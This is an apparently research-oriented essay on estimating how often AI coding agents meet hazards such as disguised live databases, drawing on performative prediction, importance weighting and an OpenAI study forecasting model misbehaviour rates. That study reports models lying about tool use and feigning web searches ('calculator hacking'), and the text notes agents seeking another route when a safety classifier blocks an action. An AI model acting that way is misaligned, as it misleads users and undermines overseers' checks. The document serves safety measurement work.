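An agent can also lead itself into hazards, for example by connecting to a server that nobody mentioned. A developer can account for some of these hazards without forecasting the new agent's behavior, by weighting only the starting situations and letting the agent act freely from there. If the new agent connects to unfamiliar servers twice as often as the old one, it will also do so in training and meet the extra hazards there. This works only if the training environments contain such servers and they respond as real ones would.

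An agent's conduct can also change how often it meets hazardous situations because other people react to it, and training environments are unlikely to reproduce those reactions. Perdomo and colleagues formalized this problem in 2020 and called it performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews the work that followed and includes the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be empty, which leads drivers to fill it.

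Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from deploying it. A developer who retrains after each release computes

$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_k)}\left[\ell(\theta;z)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an example $z$. If this process settles down, it does so at a performatively stable model, which is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces.

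If a developer retrains on each new count, whether the training rate settles depends on how strongly the world reacts to the agent. Suppose that an agent trained to expect disguised live databases asks about them often. Customers get tired of the questions and label their live databases, so fewer remain disguised. Suppose also that when the developer trains for $x$ disguised databases per 10,000 sessions, the deployed agent meets $3-0.5x$. Starting from 4, the training rate goes to 1, 2.5, 1.75 and 2.13, approaching 2. If customers react more strongly and the agent meets $5-1.5x$, training for 2 still produces a rate of 2. But a developer who starts at 2.4 gets 1.4, then 2.9, 0.65 and 4.0, with wider swings each time. Averaging each new count with the previous training rate would bring the rate toward 2, giving 2.4, 1.9 and 2.03.

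Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges to a single stable model if $\epsilon<\gamma/\beta$, and that each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$. Here $\epsilon$ is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and $\beta$ measures how fast the loss's gradient changes with the data. The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so for agents it explains the problem but doesn't guarantee that retraining will converge.

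A stable model is also not necessarily a good one. Training might make an agent as careful as possible on unfamiliar servers, while another agent that avoided them would do less harm. We can't learn this from the first agent's logs, because they contain only the situations it got into.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the theory to policies that change their environment's rewards and responses, and proves that a regularized form of repeated retraining converges if those changes are smooth. But customers may take months to adjust to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the environment depend on its own past as well as on the current policy, and its algorithm trains on samples from several deployments together. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative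 Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods in this area all aim for stable policies, which can be worse than the best available policy.

### OpenAI's forecasts

The deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues is the largest published test of whether old traffic predicts how a new model will behave. It estimates misbehaviour rates in chat, but the researchers also measured how much of their error came from changes in the traffic, which is closer to the question of how often agents meet hazardous situations.

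The new model wrote the next reply in conversations recorded with an older one, and a grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or conversations, such as harassment, and nine mostly involved misaligned conduct, such as lying about tool use. The share of flagged replies was the forecast for the new model's real conversations, which the same grading model checked after release. Of the roughly 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

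The researchers compared the forecasts with two alternatives. The first assumed that the previous model's rates would continue. The second used Challenging Prompts, a set of OpenAI tests made from real prompts that had caused misbehaviour. For the second, they related past test scores to past deployment rates and extrapolated to GPT-5.4, which was possible for nine categories.

They registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found a programming error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts and a typo in the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, which had been entered as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268. Correcting these errors made both alternatives stronger.

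The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts. Over three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while Challenging Prompts got 7 right. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave the better rate estimate in 6 of 9 categories. The one-sided p-value was 0.006 before the corrections and 0.047 after them, and the researchers say the corrected value shouldn't count as confirmatory.

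The simulation did not beat the previous model's rates overall, which was the main hypothesis. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score, with a p-value of 0.66. It won in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
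|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The score was a log loss, which weights common misbehaviour much more heavily than rare misbehaviour. If fabricated facts had been left out, the average would have favoured the simulation. The simulation was also closer on extremism, but that hardly affected the score. The test therefore provides little evidence about which method is better for rare events.

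The success of the naive forecast, which assumes a new model will have an older model's rates, supports reusing old numbers. GPT-5.2's rate was within a factor of six of GPT-5.4's in every category, while the simulation's worst forecast was 21 times too low.

### Where the forecast errors came from

That forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let $r(5.4\to5.2)$ be the misbehaviour rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations recorded with GPT-5.2, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ the rate when it continues its own, and $r(5.4)$ the real rate after release. Then

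$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{change in conversations}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{replay environment}}.$$

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed at least a factor of eight to the error in the calculator-hacking forecast. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT.

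For exposure, the relevant part is the change in conversations. The same model replies in the same environment in both cases, so if $f(s)$ is its probability of misbehaving in situation $s$,

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}=\frac{\sum_s p_{\text{old}}(s)\,f(s)}{\sum_s p_{\text{new}}(s)\,f(s)}.$$

This is encouraging, because the change in traffic between two releases altered no category's rate by more than about 2.5 times. But each sum covers many situations, so a large change in one can barely affect the total. Suppose a situation accounts for 1% of a category's misbehaviour and then becomes ten times as common. The category's rate would rise by only 9%, but a developer who kept the old training weight for that situation would be wrong by a factor of ten.

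For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, may explain some of the variation. The researchers had drawn conversations from long time windows and concluded that recent conversations might have worked better.

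Older data from different users still had some predictive value. The researchers repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. In 64% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often. In a separate analysis on its alignment blog, OpenAI found that 95% of WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from very rare ones, but a training weight off by a factor of 11 could easily change which choice looks best.

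Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that forecasts hold up when model capabilities jump, and that new tools, connectors and applications can change the traffic. Each of their forecasts was from one chat model to the next in the same series. Coding agents have had no comparable test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra cites the company's simulation of internal coding tasks, but doesn't compare the results with rates after release. OpenAI still considers targeted evaluations better for rare but severe risks.

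### How the use of agents has changed

Agents' permissions have changed a lot in the past year. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic looked at Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

This can affect the estimate for the disguised database even if the database turns up just as often. Suppose it occurs in 1 of 5,000 sessions at every level of user experience. Sessions with both the disguised database and no approvals would then be 1 in 25,000 for new users and 1 in 12,500 for experienced users. If the developer treats the absence of approvals as part of the situation, the situation's frequency doubles as users gain experience, even though the model hasn't changed.

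The longest turns, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, also grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed near 45 seconds, so a developer who tracked only the median would have missed the change. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so an estimate can go out of date even between model releases.

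The trend then partly reversed. From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the newcomers and the end of the holidays both contributed. A change in users can easily hide a change in behavior, or look like one. If experienced users skip approvals in 40% of their sessions, and newcomers who skip them in 20% add an equal number of sessions, the overall rate falls to 30% even though nobody has become more cautious.

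Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has more recent figures. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks altogether. These figures measure different things from the February ones, so the two sets don't form a trend.

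Then, on August 14, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action in the user's place. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. About 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto now include such a block. Logs from before auto mode contain no blocks of this kind, so nobody could have predicted this rate from them.

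Agents' tools have also changed. Stein studied 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. He sorted them into tools that read information, tools that analyze it, and "action" tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

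If calls followed the same pattern as downloads, the share of calls that could do direct damage would have risen 2.4-fold in 16 months. But a download only records an installation, and a developer may try a tool out and never use it again. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of 19,388 tool packages.

Public tools can at least give developers early warning of new hazards. An unofficial package for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar tools in April and August 2025. A developer who watched such releases would have had several months to consider which new hazards to count.

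### Recent windows and online estimates

The simplest way to keep up is to count only recent sessions. A short window contains few hazards, though, and a long one includes out-of-date sessions. Suppose a developer can check 50,000 sessions a week, which currently contain ten disguised live databases, and the exposure rate is growing by about 5% a week:

| Window | Average bias | Sampling error | Combined error |
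|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | −2% | 31% | 31% |
| 4 weeks | −9% | 15% | 18% |
| 12 weeks | −25% | 8% | 26% |
| 26 weeks | −44% | 5% | 44% |

The best window is four or five weeks. For a hazard ten times rarer, it is about eleven weeks, and the combined error is still about 35%. Rarer hazards therefore need longer windows, so their estimates reflect changes more slowly.

In practice, the developer doesn't know the rate of growth. The method in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) doesn't require the developer to choose a single window of history. It runs several density-ratio estimators in parallel, each with a different window, and uses another algorithm to combine their outputs. It needs as little as one unlabelled deployment record per round.

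Let $\mathcal{D}_t$ be the distribution of situations in round $t$, and let

$$V_T=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert\mathcal{D}_t-\mathcal{D}_{t-1}\rVert_1$$

be the total change over $T$ rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that the predictor's average excess loss, compared with the best predictor in its class for each round, is at most on the order of $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$, ignoring logarithms and a term that shrinks as the training set grows. If the traffic changes one-eighth as fast, the bound halves. The method doesn't need to know $V_T$ in advance, and the researchers argue that the rate is close to the best possible. The proof assumes covariate shift throughout and a fixed upper limit on the density ratio.

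For hazards, this guarantee has two weaknesses. It covers only the average over all rounds, so the estimates can be bad for a while after a sudden change like August's. Also, $V_T$ measures change across all traffic. An increase in disguised databases from 1 in 5,000 sessions to 1 in 500 would add only 0.0036 to $V_T$, whereas replacing all the traffic with entirely new situations would add 2. An estimator could therefore miss the tenfold increase and still satisfy the bound.

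Similar methods exist for label shift. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) tracks changing class frequencies without knowing how much they will drift, and its method often improved accuracy by 1% to 3% in experiments. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) updates a prior over the class frequencies as data arrives, and shows that faster adaptation reduces accuracy. Like the original label-shift method, neither method can track how many lookalike databases are live.

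### Staged release

A developer can also release the new agent to a small share of customers first and count the hazardous situations it meets. Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages, leaving it optional for large companies and cloud customers in August to give administrators time to review the change.

That order makes sense for customers but complicates measurement. Individual subscribers probably have fewer production databases than large companies, so the first stage would understate how often the agent would encounter these databases in later stages. The developer could avoid this by choosing customers at random within each plan.

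Random choice also helps separate the causes of change. Suppose half the chosen customers keep the old agent and half get the new one during the same weeks. Changes in users, seasons and outside tools affect both groups equally, so a difference in exposure between them must come from the new agent and whatever tools come with it. With 100,000 sessions in each group, a doubling from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500 would mean about 20 hazards with the old agent and 40 with the new one. This difference is 2.6 times its standard error, enough to notice but not to measure precisely.

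Reactions that develop slowly are harder to catch in a short trial. After two weeks, few customers will have learned to trust the agent, and attackers may not bother with a product that hardly anyone uses. The developer also learns the new frequencies only after training the agent, so it has to correct the training weights and train the agent again before the wider release.

### Updating an old estimate

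During a staged release, the developer has a lot of data about the old agent and a little about the new one. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them. Suppose old logs show that agents meet some other hazard in 1 of 10,000 sessions. The developer expects the rate to have changed, and decides to give the old evidence only as much influence as 2 cases in 20,000 sessions of the new agent. In the first 100,000 sessions, the new agent meets the hazard 5 times. A Beta distribution describes the prior belief, so updating it only requires adding the counts:

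$$\hat p=\frac{2+5}{20{,}000+100{,}000}=\frac{7}{120{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{17{,}000}.$$

The new sessions alone would give a rate of 1 in 20,000. The combined estimate is closer to this rate than to the old one because the new sessions supply five-sixths of the total. A 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 43,000 to 1 in 9,200. If the hazard appears in 1 of 10 training episodes, its weight is about 0.0006.

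The estimate depends on how far the developer discounts the old logs. Suppose they contain 200 cases in 2 million sessions. Counted in full, they would outweigh the new data and keep the estimate at 1 in 10,200. Scaling them down to 2 cases in 20,000 sessions amounts to being 95% confident that the new rate is between 1 in 83,000 and 1 in 3,600. The developer could check this assumption against earlier releases by counting how often the new rate fell within a range that wide. If it often fell outside, the old logs should be discounted further.

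When the agent gets a new tool, there may be no sessions to add. The estimate then equals the prior, however little the old logs have to do with the tool. Suppose that sessions with the new tool actually contain the hazard 1 time in 500, twenty times the old rate. If the cases arrive exactly as often as expected, the estimate changes like this:

| Sessions with the new tool | Cases | Estimated rate |
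|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 5,250 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1 in 1,364 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 1 in 594 |

After 1,000 sessions, the estimate is still more than ten times too low. A weaker prior would adapt sooner, but it has its own problems. The Jeffreys prior, which Williams and colleagues used to avoid rates of exactly zero, adds half a case and half a non-case, so its estimate before any sessions is 1 in 2. After 1,000 sessions without a hazard, it gives a rate of 1 in 2,002, while the prior based on old logs gives 1 in 10,500. This fivefold difference comes entirely from the choice of prior.

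The developer can rely less on the prior by splitting the rate into parts, as with the two shares for disguised databases. If a new tool only makes the agent open databases more often, the old figure of 1 live database in 250 lookalikes still holds, and the developer needs to measure only how often lookalikes turn up. If they now turn up in 1 session in 10, 400 sessions would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 15%. But if the tool also reaches servers that customers used to keep away from agents, the 1-in-250 figure may no longer hold, and checking it would again require looking up thousands of databases.

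## How do errors in the frequencies bias the trained agent?

Even after a developer has counted hazards, allowed for missing traffic and updated the count for a new agent, the estimated rate may be several times too high or too low. The effect on the agent depends on what it can see and how much is at stake. A fivefold error can be harmless or nearly as bad as ignoring the hazard.

### A general bound

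Let $p$ be the true deployment distribution and $\hat p$ the developer's estimate. Let $R_\pi(s)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ in situation $s$, and suppose that all returns lie within a range of length $B$. The value of the policy is $V_p(\pi)=\sum_s p(s)R_\pi(s)$. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p)=\tfrac12\sum_s|p(s)-\hat p(s)|,$$

which is the share of sessions that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Since $p-\hat p$ sums to zero, we can subtract the midpoint $m$ of the range from every return without changing the difference in value:

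$$|V_p(\pi)-V_{\hat p}(\pi)|=\Big|\sum_s(p(s)-\hat p(s))(R_\pi(s)-m)\Big|\le \frac B2\sum_s|p(s)-\hat p(s)|=B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p).$$

Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under $p$ and $\hat\pi$ the best under $\hat p$. Because $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ under $\hat p$,

$$V_p(\pi^*)-V_p(\hat\pi)\le\big[V_p(\pi^*)-V_{\hat p}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[V_{\hat p}(\hat\pi)-V_p(\hat\pi)\big]\le 2B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p).$$

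Suppose the disguised production database occurs in 1 of 5,000 sessions, but the developer estimates 1 of 1,000 and is otherwise right. The distance between the true and estimated distributions is then 0.0008. If a finished task scores 1 and an unfinished one scores 0, the developer misjudges a policy's success rate by at most 0.08 percentage points and loses at most 0.16 percentage points by choosing the wrong policy.

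The bound is much less useful when one outcome is far worse than the rest. Suppose wiping a live database is still as bad as 10,000 unnecessary questions, but a colleague of the user can answer within the hour, so a needless stop is only as bad as 10. If one needless stop is the unit of loss, wiping the database loses 1,000 units, and the bound on the loss from the wrong policy is 1.6 units per session. An agent that stopped in every session would lose only 1 unit per session, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy. For a developer who believed the rate was 1 in 25,000, the bound would be 0.32, but an agent that never stopped would lose only 0.2.

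*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) proves two similar bounds for training weights. One multiplies the largest possible loss by the average absolute error in the weights. The other multiplies the root mean square of the particular policy's losses over the training mix by the root mean square of the errors in the weights. For the fivefold overestimate, the second bound is 0.84 units for an agent that always resets, where the actual error is 0.8, but only 0.003 for an agent that always stops. The overestimate makes resetting look worse than it is and hardly changes the estimated value of stopping, so it pushes the agent towards caution.

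### How much evidence should make the agent stop

Let $c$ be the cost of stopping when there is no danger, and $H$ the harm that stopping prevents when there is. After seeing evidence $e$, the agent should stop if the odds of danger times $H$ exceed $c$. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the evidence, so the agent should stop when

$$\frac{P(e\mid\text{danger})}{P(e\mid\text{safe})}\;>\;\frac{c/H}{\text{prior odds of danger}}.$$

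The cut-off in the fruit experiment by Jiang and colleagues is a special case in which the agent has no evidence beyond the prior.

With $c/H=1/1{,}000$ and prior odds of about 1 in 5,000, the threshold is 5, so the agent should stop once the evidence is five times as likely in a dangerous session as in a safe one. If the developer overestimates the rate fivefold, the threshold falls to about 1 and the agent stops at the slightest sign of danger. If the developer underestimates it fivefold, the threshold rises to about 25. With no training weights, the agent learns odds of 1 to 9 and the threshold is 0.009, so it stops unless the evidence is more than 100 times as likely in a safe session as in a dangerous one.

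A database that looks like a test copy is itself evidence. Every dangerous session in the example has one, compared with about 5% of safe sessions, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. That is above 5, so the agent should stop, and it will still stop if the developer has overestimated the rate. But 20 is below 25, so a fivefold underestimate makes the agent reset every lookalike, including the live ones. (In the earlier case, where stopping until morning cost 200 questions, the threshold was 100 and resetting was right.)

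Real disguises may be imperfect. Suppose that instead of this single clue, the agent sees a risk score based on details such as table names and row counts. The score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 in safe sessions and on $d$ in dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio of a score $x$ is then $e^{dx-d^2/2}$. Here is the expected loss per million sessions, in thousands of needless stops:

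| What the agent can see | Rate 5 times too low | Correct rate | Rate 5 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the database looks like a test copy | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Weak score ($d=1$) | 199 | 191 | 370 |
| Moderate score ($d=2$) | 150 | 120 | 190 |
| Strong score ($d=6$) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

An agent that never stopped would lose 200 on this scale, and one that always stopped would lose 1,000. The overestimate is therefore much worse than ignoring the hazard when the score is weak. A fivefold error hardly matters when the score is strong, because danger is then easy to recognize.

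The overestimate changes the agent's choice when the likelihood ratio is between 1 and 5, and the underestimate changes it between 5 and 25. A wrong choice wastes at most 0.8 units on average in the first range and up to 4 in the second. But many more sessions fall in the first range when the clues are graded. With the perfect disguise, every lookalike has a ratio of 20, so only the underestimate leads to wrong choices. A developer can't tell from the exposure rate alone which error is more dangerous, and should also check which likelihood ratios the agent usually encounters.

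### Learning from estimated weights

The table assumes that training finds the best policy for whatever frequencies the developer supplies. Real learners also vary in how much a change in the weights affects them. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, analyze this for a learner trained on a biased sample of a larger data set. The developer estimates each category's chance of selection by counting, then weights the selected examples by the inverse of that estimate.

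Their proof rests on a property called distributional stability: if the weights change by a small total amount, the loss on any example changes by at most a constant times that amount. They show that a family of regularized kernel methods, which predict from an example's similarity to the training examples, has this property. For these methods, the gap in true error between training with perfect weights and training with count-based weights is at most on the order of

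$$\frac{W^2}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{\log m'}{n_0}},$$

where $W$ is the largest inverse selection probability, true or estimated, $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularization, $m'$ is the number of distinct training examples or categories, and $n_0$ is how often the rarest of them occurs in the full data. With 1,000 categories, the square root is 0.19 if the rarest has 200 cases and 0.83 if it has 10. A billion sessions help only if they contain more cases of the rarest category. Stronger regularization makes the bound smaller because it makes the learner less sensitive to all weights, including correct ones.

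Cortes and colleagues also tested the method on nine regression data sets with artificial selection bias. Count-based weights gave a lower average error than no weights on all nine. On one banking data set, the error fell from 0.903 to 0.635, close to the 0.610 with the true weights. Kernel mean matching, which chooses weights so that the average features of the two samples agree, did better than no weights on only five. On one of the other four, it raised the error from 0.685 to 0.903, so bad weights can be worse than none. For each data set, the researchers had picked the bias for which perfect weights helped most, so the gains are probably larger than usual. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, where a small change in these weights may abruptly change the result of training.

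### Large weights and the bias from limiting them

Even exact weights cause problems if some of them are very large. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give guarantees that depend on the largest weight $W$ and the mean squared weight $d_2=\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, the weighted average over $n$ examples understates the true loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by no more than

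$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2W\log(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

They also prove guarantees for weights with no upper limit, as long as $d_2$ is finite. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), a weighted classifier converges only under that condition. The condition can easily fail. For example, if the training and deployment distributions are both bell curves with the same center, $d_2$ is infinite once the deployment curve is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the training curve.

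Planted hazards are safe in this respect because their weights are tiny. In the running example, $d_2$ is 1.11, so 100,000 weighted episodes are worth about 90,000 unweighted ones. Large weights go to ordinary work that is much rarer in training than in deployment. If half-finished migrations make up 10% of deployment but 0.1% of training, each one gets a weight of 100. This raises $d_2$ to nearly 11, and the 100,000 episodes are then worth only about 9,000 unweighted ones.

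The usual remedy is to cap the weights, but capping also adds bias. Suppose a developer planted many live databases disguised as test copies, but only 50 real test copies in every 10,000 episodes. Test copies occur in about 5% of deployment sessions, so their correct weight is about 10. A cap of 5 halves their influence without changing that of the live databases. The agent then learns that 1 in 126 lookalikes is live, about twice the true share of 1 in 250, so it becomes too wary even though the developer estimated the exposure rate perfectly.

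Enabe and Provasi point out that capped weights no longer average 1, and that rescaling them restores the average but not the original proportions. In this example, rescaling would multiply the weights of live databases and test copies by the same number, so it would not change how wary the agent is.

Adil and Błasiok, who discard examples with large ratios instead of capping them, show how accurate the estimated distributions need to be. Let $K$ be the cut-off. The estimated average of a function between −1 and 1 will be within about $\varepsilon$ of the truth if ratios above $K/4$ cover at most a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment, the estimated deployment distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, and the estimated training distribution is within $\varepsilon/K$ of the true one. (Distances between distributions are total variation, defined without the factor of ½.) The strictest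 condition applies to the training distribution, which the developer controls. But for a hazard found in 1 of 5,000 sessions, $\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.0002, or an estimate could miss the hazard entirely and still be within the permitted error. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $K=10$, their upper bound on the number of labelled examples needed is on the order of $K^2/\varepsilon^2$, or ten billion.

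Rescaling the weights to average 1 within each small batch also biases the agent. In a batch of two episodes, there is a 1% chance that both contain the planted hazard. Rescaling then gives them the full weight of a normal batch, so on average the hazard counts about fifty times too much. With ten episodes per batch, the excess is only about 13%. The bias is worst when the developer rescales within a group of attempts at the same task, as might happen with GRPO. All the attempts have the same weight, so rescaling turns every weight into 1 and completely undoes the correction. The developer should rescale over the whole training set instead.

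### Correcting the weights with a second model

With plain weighting, an error in the weights carries over directly into the result. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, reduce this bias with a second model that predicts outcomes. Applied to a simple average, the idea works as follows. Let $f(x)$ be the agent's true average loss in situation $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ the prediction. The developer averages the predictions over $m$ deployment sessions and adds a weighted correction from $n$ training episodes with observed losses $y_i$:

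$$\hat V=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat f(\tilde x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w(x_i)\big(y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big).$$

In expectation, this differs from the true deployment average by

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(\hat w(x)-w(x))\,(f(x)-\hat f(x))\big].$$

The bias in the corrected estimate is a product of the errors in the weights and the predictions, so it is zero if either the weights or the predictions are right. Suppose a visible hazard occurs in 1 of 5,000 sessions, the weights assume 1 in 1,000, and the agent loses an average of 100 units in it. Plain weighting estimates a loss of 0.1 units per session, but the true figure is 0.02. If the second model predicts a loss of 90 units, which is 10% off, the corrected estimate is 0.028, and 90% of the error is gone.

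Kato and colleagues apply this correction to the loss that a regression model minimizes. They estimate $\hat w$ and $\hat f$ on one half of the data, use them on the other half, and then swap the halves. To get the usual $1/\sqrt n$ convergence, they need the product of the two errors to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which holds, for example, if each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

In their simulations, the correction helped when the main model was too simple for the data. For one curved relation with independent features, a straight-line model had a mean squared error of 7.3 without weights, 3.8 with estimated weights and 3.1 with the correction. When the model had the right form, all three errors were between 1.0 and 1.1, and the error with the correction was slightly the highest. A flexible regression without weights also had an error of about 1.0. The researchers attribute most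 of the improvement to the flexible model inside the correction. This suggests that a developer who can predict outcomes that well hardly needs the weights.

An agent developer would still be estimating the exposure rate from a sample of deployment sessions, with the usual sampling error, because the first term of $\hat V$ averages over real sessions. The method also assumes covariate shift. If the features leave out whether a lookalike is live, that assumption is false, because the average loss from resetting one is about 170 times higher in training than in deployment. If the features include it, the developer has already looked up the databases and could have counted the live ones directly.

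During reinforcement learning, the agent's losses also change with every update, so the second model would have to keep up.

### Guarantees for learned weights

Enabe and Provasi try to certify how well a model trained with learned weights will perform in deployment. They train a network to output density ratios as weights, constrained so that the weights average 1 and the weighted averages of chosen features match deployment. A developer could choose a feature that marks the hazard, and the weights would then have to reproduce the measured exposure rate even if it was wrong.

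Matching averages doesn't guarantee correct weights. In a test with two bell curves whose true ratio was known, an unconstrained network reproduced all the averages that the researchers checked, but its root-mean-square error was 0.127, against a target of 0.05. Adding the constraints reduced the error to 0.080.

The certificate is a PAC-Bayes bound. It concerns a model drawn at random from a distribution $\rho$ that training produces, and it becomes looser the further $\rho$ moves from a distribution $\pi$ that the developer fixed in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

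$$R_{\hat w}(\rho)\le \hat R_{\hat w}(\rho)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)+\ln n+2}{2n-1}},$$

where $\hat R_{\hat w}$ is the weighted average loss on $n$ training examples and $R_{\hat w}$ is its expected value. (They also prove a slightly looser version that holds at every sample size at once, so that a developer can check it during training and stop early.) The theorem requires independent examples, weights estimated from separate data, and a weighted loss between 0 and 1. Episodes built from a few templates are not independent, and in reinforcement learning the agent's own changing behavior produces the data.

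Rescaling satisfies the limit on the loss. A wiped database has a loss of 1,000 units but a weight of 0.002, so the weighted loss never exceeds 2 and the developer can divide all weighted losses by 2. With 100,000 independent episodes and 95% confidence, the square-root term is only 0.018 units per session for a policy fixed in advance. If the KL term is 1,000, the square-root term is 0.14 units.

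The main difficulty is that $R_{\hat w}$ is the loss under the estimated frequencies. The loss in deployment also includes the bias from wrong weights, and limiting that bias requires knowing the true weights. A developer who believed the rate was 1 in 25,000 could certify that an agent that always resets loses at most about 0.06 units per session, when it would actually lose 0.2.

Enabe and Provasi's own tests show how much this matters. They used records from a Portuguese bank's phone campaigns, split by date, and US census data on income, split by state. The bound was supposed to hold at least 95% of the time:

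| Change in the share of positive outcomes | Runs in which the bound held |
|---|---|
| None (three data splits) | 100% |
| 6 percentage points | 40% |
| 14 percentage points | 30% |
| 42 percentage points | 0% |

Although there were only ten runs per split, the network's weights clearly correct for a change in the visible features but can't correct for a change in what those features imply. Among lookalike databases, 69% are live in training and 0.4% are live in deployment, a larger change than any in the table.

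### Adding up the errors

Errors in an exposure rate mostly multiply. If wrong labels double the estimate and missing traffic then halves it, the two cancel. It is therefore easiest to combine them as logarithms, which add. Suppose that labelling errors typically distort the estimate by a factor of 2, missing traffic by 1.5, and changes since the logs were recorded by 2.5. "Typically" here means one standard deviation on the log scale, so about a third of errors are larger. If the three are independent, their variances add, and the typical overall error is

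$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2+(\ln 1.5)^2+(\ln 2.5)^2}\approx 3.4.$$

This is less than half of $2\times1.5\times2.5=7.5$, because independent errors often point in opposite directions.

The next table shows what each improvement would achieve. The last column applies to the perfectly disguised database with a harm of 1,000 units. The likelihood ratio there is 20 and the correct threshold is 5, so the agent wrongly resets if the estimate is more than four times too low. The chances are calculated on the assumption that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve centered on zero.

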